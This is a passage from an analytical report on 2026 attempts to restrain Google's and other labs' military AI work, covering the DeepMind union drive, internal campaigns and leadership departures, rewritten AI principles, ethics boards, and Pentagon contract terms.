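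The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly for around 1,000 staff attached to the London office. The TUC's *Workers and Machines*, a newsletter from Britain's federation of trade unions, called DeepMind the first frontier lab whose workers had sought recognition. The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

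One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the union might win "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even on Alphabet's board.

Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily in a letter on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The two sides had 20 working days for talks and could extend that period. Reuters reported that if the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

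By 1 December the staff had still not voted. Steinhorn reports that a ballot of 1,200 London staff was coming soon. The unions need more votes for recognition than against, and organisers hope that over half of the staff will vote. Steinhorn's account relies on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, so it is better evidence of the organisers' hopes than of their support in the office. They described management as "timid" since Liguori's revelations, although management had earlier tried to persuade staff that unions were undemocratic.

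The process can be slow, and unions can lose. In June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the CWU was not entitled to recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, more than a year after the union applied. A union that loses a statutory ballot must normally wait three years before applying again to represent the same group of workers.

Google has let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change*. A new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, but this access does not oblige Google to bargain with Prospect.

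### Pay, hours and holiday

Even if the unions clearly won the ballot, Google would not have to discuss its work for the Pentagon. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, though it can agree to discuss more. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management is now relying on this limit. The unions accept it in their own paperwork, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays" and does not mention military work.

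The committee can impose a procedure for negotiations, but not an agreement on ethics. A recognised union would not learn much about military contracts either. Employers must give it certain information that it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects covered by recognition, and they can withhold anything that would harm national security.

The union would therefore have to give Google a financial reason to accept its ethical demands, perhaps by giving ground on pay or calling a strike. Liguori argued in conversation with Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance, though she added that a strike was not close. London staff may have less power than this suggests, because Google also has Gemini researchers in California who could keep working.

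In Britain, a strike over military contracts would also put the union at risk of being sued. Unions are protected only if a strike is part of a "trade dispute", which must mainly concern matters such as terms of employment or working conditions. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the ruling might have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

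The DeepMind demands differ in the same way. A strike to make Google leave the Pentagon deal would resemble the BBC union's threat, while one for the right to refuse military projects would be easier to defend because it would concern employees' contractual duties.

The right to refuse would also be harder for Google to withdraw than its weapons pledge was, because an employer normally needs an employee's agreement to change an employment contract. Staff could also enforce the right in court. But the right would protect only those who used it, and Google could give the same work to someone else.

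## Senior leaders who stay to influence decisions

Some senior leaders who dislike their company's military work stay and argue in private with the people who sign the contracts, instead of resigning or protesting. This arrangement, often called a seat at the table, has an advantage over a petition or a union because a senior leader can hear about a contract early enough to change it.

Google DeepMind is the longest-running test of this idea. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis ran the lab inside Google for twelve years. He began with a promise that the military would not use its technology, and he was still in charge when Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon.

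### The promise in the 2014 sale

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, then a research company in London. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the acquisition agreement ruled out using the lab's technology "for military or intelligence purposes".

The agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know how long the promise ran or who could enforce it. A buyer normally owes such a promise to the sellers, who can release the buyer from it. Hassabis and his co-founders were among the sellers, but they worked for Google after the sale, so they might have had to sue their own employer to enforce the promise.

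The promise also became harder to apply in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. A ban on military use of DeepMind's technology was simple to apply while DeepMind was a separate lab. It is less clear whether the ban covers the merged lab's Gemini models, which former Brain researchers helped build and Google's cloud business sells.

DeepMind's founders tried to get a stronger guarantee. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the lab's leaders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google ended the talks without granting one. According to Turner, they wanted a semi-independent board, and Sundar Pichai refused.

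### Why Hassabis chose trust

Hassabis explained his next step to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, which Turner quotes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis had first wanted safety to be "trustless", so that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He came to think this was unrealistic because a board was likely to fail under pressure and a charter written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided to focus on "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he would be present when a safety question came up and colleagues who had succeeded alongside him would have a reason to listen.

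Boards sometimes fail in a crisis, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days. But Turner points out that a leader faces the same crisis with worse incentives, because the leader owns shares in the company, has friends there and has built a self-image around it. Turner also notes that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had refused him anything more formal.

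Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, reached a similar conclusion in "Trust is not Governance", an essay he wrote while still working there. Kirsch thinks Hassabis bet on trust instead of governance, and that the Pentagon contract tests that bet. He sees the contract as the latest in a series of failures that began when Google let DeepMind's ethics board lapse after a single informal meeting.

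One contract signed under government pressure is a harsh test, and a formal board might have failed it too. But a formal safeguard can at least leave evidence when it fails, as Google's published weapons pledge did. If Hassabis argues against a contract and loses, only the people present know. His defeat has no consequences unless he resigns or speaks out, and Pichai can remove this check by reassigning him.

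A senior leader's influence also protects the original limit only while that leader still wants it. Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced Google's new principles in 2025. When TIME later asked him whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise, he said he had not. He argued that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that Google needed to work with governments. He said that "nothing's changed about our principles" and described the fundamental one as requiring that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

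Turner replies that a principle has to rule something out in advance, so that people cannot talk themselves out of it. That is a fair criticism of the principle. But if Hassabis had sincerely changed his mind about military work, he may never have used his influence to oppose the Pentagon deal, so the deal is poor evidence of how much influence he had.

### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

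Hassabis had also made a personal commitment in 2018, when he signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Jeff Dean and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, signed it too, and DeepMind signed as an organisation. Eventually, 5,218 people signed.

The signatories called on governments to pass laws against weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons until such laws existed.

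Because Dean's pledge was personal, Google could not withdraw it the way it could rewrite its AI principles. However, the pledge appointed nobody to decide whether a signatory had broken it, and the word "support" is open to interpretation. A signatory could argue that Gemini is a general-purpose product, and that selling it to the Pentagon supports autonomous weapons no more than selling it spreadsheet software would.

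Turner rejects this defence. He argues that Google was supplying a military that wanted AI for such weapons, and that the company had signed away its ability to restrict particular uses. "A blindfold does not absolve responsibility", he writes. He thinks signatories who stayed at Google should have explained how staying was consistent with the pledge or admitted that they no longer held it, and that those who could do neither should have resigned.

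His reading is reasonable, though the comparison with spreadsheets is not absurd. That comparison becomes less convincing as the models become more useful for choosing targets. The pledge would have been easier to apply if it had specified what a signatory must do when an employer sells a general-purpose system without enforceable limits.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

The most detailed account of how Google's senior leaders responded in 2026 comes from Turner, who tried to stop the deal and is angry that he failed. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them. None of the people he criticises appears to have published a reply. This section therefore gives only his version, except where press reports support it.

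Turner began in January with a different aim. After federal officers killed two people, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. On 9 February he wrote to Dean, who had publicly condemned one of the killings. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, and none of them replied. But Dean agreed to have lunch with him a few weeks later.

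Before they could meet, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and Turner began trying to stop a similar deal at Google. At a Paris conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak out. Russell told the audience that the association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic, and nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour. Turner says the association never held the poll or issued a statement. He says its interim director gave him several reasons, including that it needed more time to write one and that Anthropic had already made its own.

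Inside Google, Turner organised a petition to Dean. It gathered about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google Research within a day or two, more than twice the figure in early press reports. The signatories asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed their red lines. Unlike the later letter to Pichai, this petition went to someone who probably agreed with it. Turner wanted Dean to feel that his colleagues backed him and that he had a responsibility to act.

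Many signatories objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but they asked for protection only for Americans because they thought this would improve their chances. Turner regrets that choice and says they made a concession before negotiations began.

In March, Dean went further in public than any other Google executive by signing an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of outsiders, in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The non-profit Protect Democracy organised the brief among AI professionals, including employees of Anthropic's competitors. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

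The signatures had some effect. On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Project Maven in 2018. A former official told the newspaper that the brief had added to these concerns. Turner therefore has reason to think he made the Pentagon more hesitant, though the evidence comes from anonymous sources and the hesitation lasted only a few weeks. The hesitation could even have made the eventual contract worse, because fear of another Maven would have given the Pentagon more reason to insist that Google give up any veto. Nobody has reported that this happened.

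According to Turner, senior managers told him throughout March not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo predicting that they would, but it did not persuade them. If his account is accurate, trust in senior leaders may have discouraged objections while the terms were still open, since people who might have objected had been told that someone more powerful was already handling the matter.

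Turner brought a 25-page proposal to lunch with Dean on 17 March. It called for contract limits and a body to review military deals, which Turner suggested Dean lead. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner reveals nothing else about the conversation, although it is the most important meeting in his account.

Turner would expect a resignation threat from Dean to have produced at least some binding terms, so he infers that Dean never made one. This assumes that a threat would have worked, which Turner needs to prove. Dean might have threatened to resign and still won no binding terms, since Pichai also had to consider what the government would do to Google if the company refused.

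On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. They did not respond at first. After a reminder, one referred him to more junior staff, who liked the proposal but told him an answer would take months. Turner went back to the senior pair, reminded them of the Pentagon's July deadline, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They never gave him an assessment.

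There may be an innocent explanation, as Turner accepts. A research scientist had sent busy people a long, unsolicited document, and some of them may have known about negotiations they could not discuss. Still, Hassabis had asked for an evaluation, and the people he asked did not provide one before the company signed.

Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. on 27 April from a group chat on Signal. He says Google never announced it internally. In his view, the contract's wording on weapons and surveillance was not binding. He left on 9 June.

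### Why Turner looked for one irreplaceable person

Turner had considered a strike, a sit-in and a mass resignation, and expected all of them to fail. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, because a few people who are hard to replace drive progress in AI. He first thought of recruiting ten such people, then decided that Dean might be enough. Dean was Google's thirtieth employee, helped to lead the Gemini project and was exceptionally well regarded inside the company. In the invented signing decision, Google would back down under a threat of retaliation only if 60 people left, and Turner was looking for one person whose departure would harm Google as much as losing all 60.

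He also worried that the company could break up a coalition. If several senior researchers threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer the most important ones a $15 million bonus to stay. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that resigning could change anything, and they would stay too. Turner's figure is hypothetical, but a DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stop them from leaving for competitors (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026).

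An invented example shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose ten people agree to resign, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of going through with it. If Google would back down only when all ten left, they would have a 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent, chance of succeeding. One equally determined person who was important enough to make Google back down alone would have an 80 per cent chance.

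But if any six of the ten would be enough, and each member decides independently, the coalition's chance rises to about 97 per cent. A coalition is therefore weak when it needs nearly everyone, or when one member's change of mind spreads to the rest, which Turner expected to happen.

Turner's plan tried to combine both approaches. Several senior employees had signalled to him that they would take a stand if Dean did so first, so Dean could act without waiting for others or being isolated. But the plan depended entirely on Dean, and once he declined to lead the review body, Turner had nobody comparable to ask. Turner did not expect Hassabis to resign over the deal and hoped only that he might secure some transparency.

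### The departures of August 2026

On 5 August, Google announced that Dean was leaving and that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and now reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

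No public evidence shows that the Pentagon deal caused either change. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean left with several colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop, and said they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. He said they were leaving on good terms and that Google was investing in the new company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). The good terms and the investment make a protest seem unlikely, though Dean could have had more than one reason to go.

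Turner added a note to his essay praising Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that nothing public linked Dean's departure to the deal. That acknowledgement weakens the praise somewhat. Dean no longer works for a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, but if he left for other reasons, his departure put no pressure on Google over its military work.

Hassabis's move has plausible commercial explanations. Google had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and engineers told Nolan that the company was shifting power from London to its California headquarters. Google denied this and said Hassabis's role was expanding.

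The announcements did support Turner's belief that a few individuals matter a lot to Google. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 per cent that day, a loss many times larger than the value of any Pentagon contract, although investors may also have been reacting to the late models. But a costly departure is useful as a threat only if the person makes a demand first, and no report suggests that Dean made one.

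### The case for staying

A leader who stays can argue that influence is most useful when it is private. Executives may be more willing to change course if nobody embarrasses them in public, and a leader who reveals a private argument may not hear about the next contract. Turner's account offers some support for this because it describes an effort that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. While looking for a way to reach Hassabis, he learned that an unnamed senior person was working hard to stop the deal.

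Google has also turned down military work in private. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal was among those selected. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg found records that referred to an internal ethics review before the withdrawal. If the records are right, people inside Google stopped the company's work on a weapons project, and the public learned of it only through a leak. It is unclear whether a senior leader influenced the review or it would have reached the same decision anyway.

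Hassabis's presence may also have prevented a worse contract, as Turner concedes, but Turner thinks the final terms were close to the worst he could imagine. The comparison with OpenAI supports his view. OpenAI obtained tighter wording on surveillance within days of a public backlash, while Google's senior leaders had two months and, in Turner's judgement, got less.

Another reason to stay is to save influence for a more important decision. A lab might one day have to decide whether to release a system that its developers cannot reliably control. A leader who believes this could reasonably accept a bad military contract to have a say in that decision, especially if xAI would supply the Pentagon anyway. Turner agrees that xAI would, and that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. He still wanted Google to walk away, because a second refusal might have encouraged other companies to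 resist.

### The case against staying

Any influence senior leaders had over the Pentagon deal produced little visible result. Turner says the contract contains no binding concession to the employees who raised ethical concerns, and he asks when taking part in decisions would ever produce one if it could not do so here. The deal concerned uses that several of Google's leaders had publicly promised not to support.

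Saving influence is also risky because influence can disappear. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time before August. Dean's influence at Google ended when he left. Hassabis may still have some through his new job at Alphabet, and Google has other senior forums. Google (2026) describes an "AGI Futures Council" of senior managers and Alphabet board members that complements its reviews of new models. But approving a model's release is a different decision from approving the customer who will use it.

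Turner also objects that saving influence can explain why someone avoids a risky public statement, but not why they refuse to help in ways that carry almost no risk. After the Paris conference, he asked the association's interim director for private introductions to decision-makers at Google and got no reply. People can ignore such a request for other reasons, including doubts about the person making it.

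Turner argues that when someone signs a pledge and stays after their company appears to break it, everyone they deal with learns that they will not act on their commitments. If Hassabis told Pichai next year that he would resign over a contract, Pichai would have a reason to doubt him. This effect is weaker if the leader openly explains why the deal does not violate the pledge, because other people can then judge the explanation instead of assuming that the pledge never meant much.

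### What evidence could settle the question

The final contract alone cannot show whether Google's leaders tried to restrain it, because the text would be the same whether they fought hard and lost or did nothing. Earlier drafts would be better evidence. Organisers of the April letter said that Google had proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the early drafts made those limits enforceable and the Pentagon weakened them, somebody at Google had at least tried. If Google's first draft was already as weak as the final contract, the case for private influence would look much worse.

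Records of rejected contracts would also help, particularly if they showed who had objected. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is one example of a rejection, but nobody outside the company knows how many others there are. A leader with influence should be able to point to decisions that changed after they intervened, even if the company releases the details only years later.

Dean could now describe what he did in March and April, although confidentiality obligations and Google's investment in his company may discourage him. His departure and Hassabis's new role also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. If Google's next military contracts have noticeably weaker limits, the two men may have been restraining the company. If the limits stay the same, the men probably had little effect, though changes in the law or in the Pentagon's demands could produce either result.

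Before negotiations begin, a leader who wants to stay could write down which contract terms they would resign over and give the document to someone with permission to publish it after the company signs. That would make it easier to tell whether the deal had crossed their line. The 2018 pledge was public but named no contract terms, so Dean and Hassabis could remain at Google without having to say whether the deal had crossed theirs.

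## Company principles and ethics boards that were rewritten or dissolved

A senior leader's influence ends when they leave or change their mind. A company can try to make a limit last longer by publishing principles that rule out certain work, or by appointing an ethics board to review projects before executives commit to them.

Written principles work mainly through the company's own staff. Salespeople can skip bids that clearly break the rules, and lawyers can cite the text when they object. Executives who want to go ahead must then explain themselves to colleagues who have read the same document. An ethics board adds people whose job is to compare projects with the principles. They can restrain the company only if they see a project early, form their own view of it, and can penalize executives for ignoring them, usually by going public.

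### Google's list of 2018

In June 2018, during the protests over Project Maven, Google published seven objectives for its AI work and a list of applications it would not pursue. It called them "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. The list covered:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and any other technology meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them
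- AI that collects or analyses information for surveillance in breach of internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose conflicted with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google would therefore weigh benefits against risks for harmful technology in general, but it ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever their benefits.

Google kept some discretion. It said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom. A later version, *AI Principles*, ended with the caveat that "this list may evolve".

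Four months after publishing the list, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job.

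Google might have lost the bid anyway because of the missing certifications. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reports that Google also said it would have competed for portions of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single vendor. Aileen Black, who had helped sell Maven, said Google was "heavily pursuing" defence contracts that used several cloud providers, according to Edwards (2018). The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and, in December 2022, split its replacement among four companies, including Google, whose 2018 list was still in force.

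JEDI is therefore weak evidence that the principles kept Google away from the military. The first reason Google gave for not bidding in 2018 was its uncertainty about how the Pentagon would use its services, but it accepted the same uncertainty on a classified network in April 2026.

### The removal of the prohibitions in 2025

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced new principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users. They also cited common standards that governments and international bodies had published since 2018, and a global competition in which they wanted democracies to lead. They did not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the old and new principles to see that Google had dropped both prohibitions.

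Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It kept its commitment to international law and human rights, and said it would judge specific work by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "our values and our intent has not changed". He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. He also argued that capable models were now widely available, including Chinese and open-source ones. That argument applies better to older models than to the ones the Pentagon wanted, which were the newest available and better than any it could download.

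Demis Hassabis told TIME in April 2025 that the principles themselves had not changed (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Turner objects that this could not be true, because Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the prohibitions. When Turner pointed out the discrepancy in an internal channel, many colleagues said they were disappointed.

Hassabis based his claim on the test of benefits against harm, which was also in the 2018 text. But that text required Google to refuse a weapons project even if it passed the test, and since 2025 Google has not had to. Turner is therefore right about the principles as written. Hassabis could still be right about Google's intentions if its leaders would turn down the same projects without being required to.

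Many of Google's engineers did not want to rely on that. Nolan traces the union drive at DeepMind to the February 2025 change, which came more than a year before the classified deal.

### OpenAI's policy change of January 2024

OpenAI had dropped a broader ban a year before Google did. Its usage policies for customers had prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January 2024, the company removed the general ban on military use but still prohibited customers from using its services to harm people or develop weapons.

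OpenAI presented the rewrite as a way to make its rules clearer. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to improve defences against drones.

The old ban was crude, since it covered a military hospital as well as a targeting cell, but it was easy to apply. A reviewer only had to know who the customer was, whereas applying a ban on causing harm requires knowing what the customer does with the model.

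### Google's advisory council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced an outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019 and abolished it nine days later. The company chose the eight members, who included academics, a former US diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year to advise on issues such as facial recognition, but they could not stop a project. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

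Google's council broke up over its membership. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google said the council could not function as it had wanted, and closed it before the first meeting. The public had learned nothing about the projects the council might have examined. The petitioners had objected to one appointment, but closing the council also removed an outside check on Google.

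Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success with an ethics board it set up in 2018. The company appointed the members, including academics, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience, and consulted them about new products. They could only advise, but could publish their advice. In 2019 they recommended against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off.

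In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones meant to stop school shootings, which went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. The board criticised the plan in public, and Axon paused it on 5 June. Nine members resigned anyway, saying they had lost faith in the company. Smith said he had wanted to start a public conversation.

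Axon's board had much more influence than Google's council because its members had seen the plan, had taken a recorded vote and were free to talk about it. Outsiders could tell exactly what advice Smith had ignored, and the company backed down in three days. But the members who resigned were no longer there to object to the next product. Axon created a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

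### Google's withdrawal from the drone contest

Google left the Pentagon's drone contest in February 2026, a year after it deleted its weapons ban. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) first reported the withdrawal and the ethics review that may have caused it. The article was published on 28 April, the day after Google signed its classified deal.

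Over six months, contestants had to work in stages to turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for the swarm. Later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. The Pentagon openly sought an interface that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the drones, as quoted in SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*.

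Google submitted a proposal at about the time its managers were encouraging national security work. Tom Lue, a vice president, told staff at a DeepMind meeting in January that the company was "leaning more" into national security, TechSpot reports. Google withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting the proposal.

Google cited a lack of resources when it withdrew. It later told Bloomberg that it wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, and it did not answer questions about the review. A staff shortage could have contributed to the withdrawal. Employees began organising the petitions against the Pentagon deal about two weeks after Google withdrew, so the petitions could not have influenced the decision.

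Other labs reached different conclusions about the same contest. OpenAI and xAI took part. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was defending its red lines in talks with the Pentagon. Anthropic had judged that the proposal stayed within those red lines, but it was not selected. Google's reviewers may have been stricter than Anthropic, even though they had no explicit weapons ban to apply.

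If the review did cause the withdrawal, it is the best evidence for Hassabis's position. He had told Axios that Google had "the right committees" to think through difficult trade-offs, and in this case they apparently turned down a weapons project that the new principles would have allowed.

### Why review could work for the contest but not for "any lawful use"

The drone contest was easy to review. The Pentagon had described the product and the stages of its development, so reviewers could see that it would involve targeting. Google's own engineers would have had to build it, and the company could withdraw before they did. Google also had little to lose by withdrawing, since it gave up only the chance of a prize, and nobody has reported that the government threatened to punish the company.

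In April, the Pentagon was asking for access to Gemini for any lawful government purpose. Reviewers could read the contract but could not learn from it which uses the Pentagon would choose. Their only chance to object was before Google signed, because afterward the company had no veto over lawful operations and no reliable way to observe them on a classified network.

This makes Google's test of benefits against risks very hard to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military uses Gemini for 1,000 tasks. Each harmless task brings one unit of benefit, each harmful task does 200 units of damage, and Google requires benefits to be at least three times the harm.

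| Harmful tasks out of 1,000 | Benefit | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 200 | Passes, at about 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 998 | 400 | Fails, at about 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 995 | 1,000 | Fails, as harm exceeds benefit |

The result depends on whether one or two tasks in 1,000 are harmful, which Google cannot observe. Turner, who welcomed the drone decision, likewise argues that Google cannot weigh the harms of a deal without knowing what the Pentagon will do under it.

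Google also distinguishes the two cases by whether it builds custom models. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving access to its models stops short of developing bespoke ones for the Pentagon. Google had already listed the difference between general-purpose and custom work as a factor in 2018 and 2025. Hassabis had also told Perrigo that Google's bespoke work would focus on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

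The distinction is reasonable when a weapon needs a lot of custom engineering. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. But analysts can use a general-purpose model on a server to sort surveillance data or suggest targets, with little or no help from Google's engineers. As models improve, more military work will fall into the category that Google examines less closely.

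### How companies remove safeguards

Rewording is the easiest method to detect if the old text was public. Journalists caught OpenAI's deletion within two days. A company can also keep the text and change how it interprets a term such as "appropriate human oversight", which leaves no edit to find.

A safeguard can lose its resources while keeping all its formal powers. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team had never received that share. A body that reviews military contracts could similarly lose its lawyers or security-cleared staff, and then approve contracts because it had no time to examine them.

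Vacancies can disable an oversight board without dissolving it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that examines counterterrorism surveillance, needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members and left one, so the board still existed but could not start new investigations. DeepMind's original ethics board stopped meeting after its first session, without Google having to dismiss anyone.

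In a reorganisation, managers can move reviewers away from the decisions they used to check. DeepMind's health division had an independent panel that published annual reports on its work with British hospitals. Google dissolved the panel after announcing in 2018 that the division would move into Google Health. In early 2024 Wired reported that Google had also split up the team that checked projects against its AI principles. Either change could have had an ordinary business reason, which makes such reorganisations hard to challenge. Nolan suggests that the August 2026 reshuffle removed a layer between DeepMind and its parent company, while Google says the lab will keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

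A company can also use a type of contract that its review rules do not cover. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes reviews before models and applications launch, but a company can sell an existing model to a new customer without a launch. Google says it also reviews public-sector contracts. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* notes that the classified deal amended an existing contract, so a rule that applied only to new contracts would not have covered it. Google has not published enough about its review process for outsiders to know whether it has that gap.

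A lab's rule can also be bypassed when another company sells its models. In October 2023, when OpenAI still prohibited military use, Microsoft pitched OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to the Pentagon to help train battlefield software. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models through its own cloud and on its own terms, so the ban in OpenAI's usage policies did not stop Microsoft.

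## What the military contracts permit, and who interprets them

A contract can restrain the military more than a company's own principles can, because the Pentagon signs it and may face legal consequences for breaking it. The company can rewrite its principles without asking anyone, and its customers never agreed to follow them. How much a contract restrains the military depends on its exact words and on who interprets them.

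OpenAI said its Pentagon agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". But a State Department official wrote that the same contract permits "all lawful use" of OpenAI's systems, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026). Both descriptions have some basis in the text, which combines a very broad permission with a list of limits.

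### What the public has seen

OpenAI posted its main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added the amendment on 2 March. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) attributes Google's terms to The Information, a technology news site that cited one person familiar with the deal. Anthropic has described the two exceptions it wanted, though less precisely than a contract clause would.

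The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained the only contract papers that the government itself has released. The 400-odd pages cover the 2025 prototype deals and later amendments. Only one document, OpenAI's, concerns deployment on classified networks. In September, The Intercept's Sam Biddle was still waiting for the equivalent papers for the other companies.

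The papers include two versions of the same part of OpenAI's agreement. The phrase "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected, comes from a section on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" in an amendment numbered P00003. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to an amendment with this number on 6 February. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but Biddle reports that the government blacked out all the text beneath it. A Pentagon spokesperson said "minimal refusal rates" does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, but the Pentagon could have obtained the same thing in other words.

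The released pages give more detail about what the labs owe the Pentagon. For example, the labs must provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

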